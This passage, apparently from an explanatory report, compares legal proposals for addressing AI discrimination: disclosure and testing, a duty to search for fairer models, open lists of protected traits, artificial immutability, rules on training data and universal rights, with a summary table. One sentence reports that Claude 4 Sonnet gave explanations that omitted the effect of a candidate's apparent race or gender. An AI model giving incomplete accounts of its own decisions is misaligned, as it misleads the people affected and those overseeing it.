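Raman and colleagues do not propose a new right to sue, but an injured person could use the test results in an ordinary discrimination claim. Anna, for example, could learn that her chatbot takes account of users' names, and perhaps find a test showing that it suggests lower salaries to women. A regulator could also penalise a company for failing to test or disclose, if a statute gave it that power.

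New York City's audit law shows the weakness of this approach. Few employers published audits, and the law did not require them to change anything even when the result was very poor. Raman and colleagues concede that disclosure does not guarantee accountability, but they argue that companies have sometimes changed a system after a public audit, and that researchers don't yet know enough to write good rules about results. Collecting data on users' identities also carries risks, especially for gay people and non-citizens, so Raman and colleagues would restrict who can see it.

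They also object to deciding which systems to regulate by a single threshold, such as the computing power used in training. A simple credit-scoring formula can do more harm than a huge model. They would consider how severe the harm could be, whether people can avoid the system, how many it affects and which groups suffer most.

### Make companies look for a fairer model

Banks and colleagues want to keep the existing protected attributes and rebuild discrimination law around unequal effects. Several others propose legislation to do this. In a 2024 article for Brookings, an American think tank, Chiraag Bains called on Congress to pass a disparate impact law covering every use of AI that affects people's rights and opportunities. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability* urges states to write disparate impact doctrine into their own statutes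 so that federal officials cannot remove it.

The most important change would be to make companies, rather than claimants, search for a less discriminatory alternative. Emily Black and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should have a duty to do this before they use a model. Suppose a vendor trains 20 versions of a screening model that differ only in their random starting values. All 20 predict job performance about equally well, but the ratio of Black to white applicants' pass rates ranges from 0.71 to 0.84. At present, a rejected applicant has to find the version with the 0.84 ratio without the vendor's data. With a duty to search, she would have to prove only the disparity, and the vendor would have to show that it had looked for a fairer version and had a good reason for not using it.

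Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* (2026), would also make developers justify their systems, after an assessment before release modelled on environmental reviews. To identify proxies, he proposes a test based on mutual information, a measure of how much one fact reveals about another. For race *R* and a feature *F*, the standard formula is

*I(R; F) = Σ p(r, f) log₂ [p(r, f) / (p(r) p(f))]*

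where the sum runs over every combination of race and feature, and *p* is the share of people in each category. With two groups of equal size, the result is 0 bits if the feature reveals nothing about race and 1 bit if it reveals race completely. In the earlier example of a firm's past applicants, 60% of the Black applicants and 5% of the white ones wrote in a dialect, so dialect carries about 0.28 bits of information about race.

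An average of this kind can be low even for a serious proxy. If only 10% of Black applicants and no white applicants use the dialect, the figure falls to about 0.05 bits. A regulator who set the threshold at 0.1 bits would overlook a penalty for using the dialect, even though it would fall only on Black applicants. The four-fifths rule can also miss such a penalty.

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After SFFA*, doubts that defendants should have to produce the alternative models. He thinks claimants are better placed to hold companies accountable, provided they can get testing data. But applicants rarely have such data, and most could not afford to train alternative models if they did. A duty to search for alternatives also needs a limit, because a company can always train another model.

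An employer that rents a general-purpose model cannot retrain it but can compare several models and prompts. In the experiment by Zollo and colleagues, choosing a different model to summarise CVs narrowed the racial gap in interviews. The employer would have to repeat the comparison whenever the supplier updated the model.

The most serious threat to this proposal is a possible Supreme Court ruling that the law cannot press companies to take racial effects into account. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, considers asking for an exception for AI, since people can often detect a model's bias only through its results. It rejects that idea because the law would then protect a person rejected by software better than one rejected by a manager, and it favors keeping effects tests for human decisions too.

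The chapter bases this partly on a survey of 75 federal and state bills from 2022 to 2024. Of the 44 that were expressly about bias in AI, about 82% regulated a system's results, usually through testing or audits. The chapter takes this as a sign of what legislators want discrimination law to do in general. The inference is weak because legislators may trust software less than they trust managers. Colorado, one of the few states to pass a broad law of this kind, has since repealed it.

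### Open the list

A stronger effects test does not help someone whom a model rejects for a trait that no statute lists. The simplest remedy is to list the trait. In 2019 California amended its discrimination laws to define race as including hair texture and protective hairstyles such as braids and locks, and many other states have followed. States could protect dialect in the same way. But a legislature cannot list a group that does not exist until a company releases a model.

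*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) examines what European courts could do with the existing list. It discusses the view that some algorithmic decisions amount to direct discrimination, which a company generally cannot justify. Such a claim would be powerful, but would still require a connection to a listed attribute.

Article 14 of the European Convention shows how an open list works. A claimant must show that the state treated her differently from someone in a comparable situation because of an "identifiable characteristic". The state must then show that it pursued a legitimate aim by proportionate means. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted "other status" generously. In *Clift v. United Kingdom* (2010), it accepted the length of a prisoner's sentence as such a status.

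The court examines some grounds more closely than others. It requires very weighty reasons for treating people differently by sex or sexual orientation, and has said that nothing can justify a difference based solely or decisively on ethnic origin. It is usually more lenient about other grounds. Without this distinction, opening the list could weaken existing protections, since a company might be allowed to justify direct race discrimination as easily as a preference for users of one web browser.

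To help people against companies, legislators would have to put the open list into ordinary statutes, as Finland has done. Its Non-Discrimination Act covers "other personal characteristics" and applies to private firms. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal considered a credit company's refusal to lend a man money for an online purchase. The company's scoring system used his sex, age, first language and place of residence, and gave him a lower score than a woman or a Swedish speaker would have received. The tribunal held that this was discrimination because the company had judged him by statistics about other people without looking at his own finances. It prohibited the practice and threatened a fine of €100,000.

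Most of the traits in that case were already on Finland's list. A legal claim based only on an unlisted trait would be weaker. If an insurer charged more to users of one browser, a customer could make the insurer explain why. But if the insurer's records showed that those users filed more insurance claims, a court would probably accept the explanation. An open list would mainly prevent distinctions made without a good reason.

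Opponents of an open list fear that companies could not know beforehand which of their choices a court would reject. Supporters can answer that a short, honest explanation would be enough to justify most minor distinctions. Groups defined by hundreds of weak signals are a harder problem for supporters, because even an open list may not cover them.

### Protect people from criteria they cannot know or change

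Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, tries to solve that problem in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022). She accepts that groups created by algorithms differ from traditional protected groups. Dog owners and sad teenagers, two of her examples, have not suffered what women or ethnic minorities have. But she argues that people can't adapt to criteria they don't know about, just as they can't change their age. In her view, such criteria work like immutable traits and can keep people from important goals.

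She identifies five sources of this artificial immutability. The first is opacity, when people don't know the criterion. The second is vagueness, when they know too little about it to act on it. The third is instability, when it keeps changing, for example with each update of a model. The fourth is involuntariness and invisibility, as when software measures eye movements that a person cannot control or notice. The fifth is the lack of a social concept, when no human idea corresponds to the group.

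Under a law based on this theory, a claimant would have to show that a company sorted her by a criterion she could not reasonably know, understand or change, and that this kept her from something important, such as a job or a degree. She would not have to belong to a listed group or name the group she belonged to. The company's inability to explain its model would help her case, whereas it may defeat her claim under a law that requires an identifiable characteristic.

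The theory's main weakness is its breadth. Almost every decision by a large neural network is opaque in Wachter's sense, including good ones, and so is an interviewer's hunch. Kim and Eisler call human thought "the original black box". People can also pretend to meet a criterion once they know it. A bank that published exactly how it detects fraud would help fraudsters avoid detection. A legislature could meet some of these objections by covering only important decisions and letting companies justify secrecy, but judges would then have to decide how much control each applicant deserves over her own prospects.

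The theory also could not replace the existing law. Duke Power's diploma rule would pass most of Wachter's tests because it was clear, stable and known to everyone, and a worker could in principle go back to school. Yet the rule kept Black workers out of the better jobs for no good reason. Wachter offers her theory as a way to bring more groups within the law, and it works better as an addition to the effects test than as a substitute.

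### Regulate how companies train models

Abiri and Towfigh think that all rules about results come too late. They argue that a model trained mostly on English-language, Western text takes the majority's understanding of the world as its default and treats every other understanding as a deviation. They call this epistemic subordination. In their view, alignment (the later training that makes a model follow human values) changes the model's output but not what it has learned, so the law should regulate the training data, the alignment methods and the model's design.

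Abiri and Towfigh first argue that discrimination law depends on a neutral baseline. When a bank rejects applicants from one neighbourhood, a court can ask what a fair lending process would have done. They argue that no such comparison is possible for a general-purpose model, because its biased outputs are its normal behaviour. They add that there is no single practice to strike down, but Title VII largely answers that point by allowing a decision-making process to be treated as one practice when its parts can't be separated.

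A paired test needs no neutral baseline because it compares a model's outputs with each other. It can show that a chatbot gives Anna a lower salary figure than Mark without establishing what an unbiased chatbot would have suggested. Researchers found the penalty for dialect in the same way, by giving models the same message in two dialects.

Abiri and Towfigh also say that nobody can reduce the bias by isolating and removing a variable inside the model. Karvonen and Marks came close with their edit for race and gender, which removed most of the hiring gap. They did not remove every stereotype the models had learned, but an employer needs only a fair ranking of applicants.

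However, a paired test cannot detect a bias that affects everyone's answers in the same way. Suppose a chatbot describes only the heart attack symptoms that are typical of men. It gives Anna and Mark identical advice, so the test finds nothing, but the advice is more dangerous for Anna. A religious school that uses a model to plan lessons may get the same secular assumptions as every other school. Kim and Eisler expressly exclude harms caused by sameness from their claim that existing law is adequate. Raman and colleagues add that swapping identity words can mislead researchers, for instance by confusing nationality with race.

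The baseline argument is also strong for images. A request for "a judge" contains no identity to swap, so someone has to decide what the pictures should look like. In Stanford Law Review Online (2026), Hoang Pham, Hannah Cha and Rashon Poole argue that many disputes over AI bias are really about whether a model should mirror the world as it is or promote a more inclusive one. A test cannot settle that question. So Abiri and Towfigh are wrong about hiring tools, dialect and salary advice, where the law can compare two answers, but right about many stereotyped images and shared cultural assumptions.

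They do not offer a full regulatory proposal, so it is unclear what anyone would have to prove. A regulator might have to show that a developer broke a rule about its data or methods, and an individual might have no claim at all. They cite research that could make such rules practical. In one design, a general model consults smaller models, each trained on the knowledge and norms of one community. In other projects, community members review training examples, or developers train a model to represent a range of values instead of the majority's preference.

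Raman and colleagues doubt that anyone knows enough about training to regulate it this way, because researchers cannot yet reliably predict how changing the data will affect a model's later uses. Removing prejudice can also remove useful knowledge. For example, a model trained to avoid racist language may no longer recognise old clauses in property deeds that barred people of some races from living on the property. Abiri and Towfigh could reply that the projects they favour mostly add minority perspectives rather than delete material. But a government would still have to decide how much material from each culture is enough, and in the United States developers would probably challenge that decision as control over speech.

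Rules about training data differ from laws that forbid a model to consider an applicant's race. The Harvard Law Review chapter found such restrictions on inputs in only two of its 75 bills. It warns that they can shield discrimination, because a company can truthfully say that it withheld an applicant's race from the model even if the model inferred it. Illinois legislators first proposed to stop employers' AI from considering race, but the law they passed in 2024 bans AI that has a discriminatory effect.

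### Give everyone the same rights

Legislators could also stop relying on group membership and require companies to make accurate decisions, give reasons, correct mistakes and sell safe products, whoever the customer or applicant is. Under these duties, a person rejected because of her browser would have the same rights as a person rejected because of her race. The duties would also avoid the constitutional dispute over effects tests, because companies would not have to count anyone by race.

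What a claimant must prove would depend on the duty. Under a right to an explanation, she would have to show only that a company used AI in an important decision and did not explain the decision. A bill introduced in New Jersey in 2024 would have let employees contest such a decision and demand specific written reasons. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* points out that most American employees have no such right when a manager decides without software. If the law banned AI from certain decisions, such as dismissing workers, the claimant would have to prove only that the employer had used it, without evidence of intent or unequal results. But the ban would also exclude software that was fairer than the managers it replaced.

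The chapter's main objection to rights of notice and appeal is that they correct one decision at a time. If a model marks down thousands of women, a few may appeal and win while the model continues as before. Explanations can also mislead, as Claude 4 Sonnet's did when they left out the effect of a candidate's apparent race or gender.

A model can meet a general duty of accuracy while making far more mistakes about a small group. Suppose it makes the right decision for 97% of the people in a group that makes up 90% of applicants, and for 77% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 95%, which a regulator might well accept, but people in the smaller group are almost eight times as likely to suffer a mistake. To notice this, the regulator would have to measure accuracy for each group, and so would have to decide which groups to measure.

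An accurate model would also leave in place the racial gaps that Banks and colleagues trace to existing inequality in wealth, schooling and health. Those who would abandon group-based rules can answer that this inequality should be addressed through taxes, schools and hospitals, not by the company that measures it. Supporters of effects tests reply that employers and lenders help maintain the inequality when they use such a model even though a fairer one would work equally well for them.

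### How far each proposal reaches

In this table, "yes" means that the proposal would give the injured person a remedy or make a company correct the problem, if a legislature adopted it and the courts upheld it.

| Proposal | A screening tool rejects an applicant | A model marks someone down for dialect | An image generator produces stereotypes | A chatbot changes its answers to suit the user's identity |
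|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law, enforced by lawsuits | Yes, if the trait is listed and she can get the records | Partly: she must link dialect to race or national origin, and averages can hide the penalty | Rarely: usually nobody has made a decision about her | Partly: some laws on services apply, but the difference is hard to discover |
| Disclosure and testing | Partly: it can reveal a gap but gives her no remedy | Partly: only if someone thinks to test dialect | Partly: a large sample shows the pattern, but nobody has to change it | Partly: users learn that the chatbot personalises answers, but get no remedy |
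| Stronger effects test with a duty to search | Yes: the company must look for a fairer model | Partly: a search that compares only racial averages may miss it | No: the test still needs a decision or a service that the law covers | Partly: only where the law covers the advice |
| Open list | Yes, even for an unlisted trait, unless the company can justify using it | Yes: dialect is an identifiable characteristic, though some jobs justify a language test | No: she must still show that someone treated her worse | Partly: it could add politics or education, but she must show that her answer was worse |
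| Artificial immutability | Yes, if she could not know or change the criterion | Usually: she learned the dialect as a child and does not know that it counts | No: the picture does not sort her into a group | Partly: she cannot see the criterion, but must show that it kept her from an important goal |
| Rules on training | Partly: they may reduce bias, but an employer's prompt can bring it back | Partly: developers could add dialect to the data, but earlier feedback training did not remove the penalty | Yes, if someone can decide whom the pictures should show | Partly: they may reduce stereotypes, but some answers should differ |
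| The same rights for everyone | Partly: she gets reasons and corrections, but an accurate model may still reject most of her group | Partly: she can challenge a false inference if the explanation reveals it | Rarely: a picture of an imaginary judge is not false or unsafe | Partly: the rules cover false facts and some dangerous advice, but not reasonable advice given mainly to one sex |
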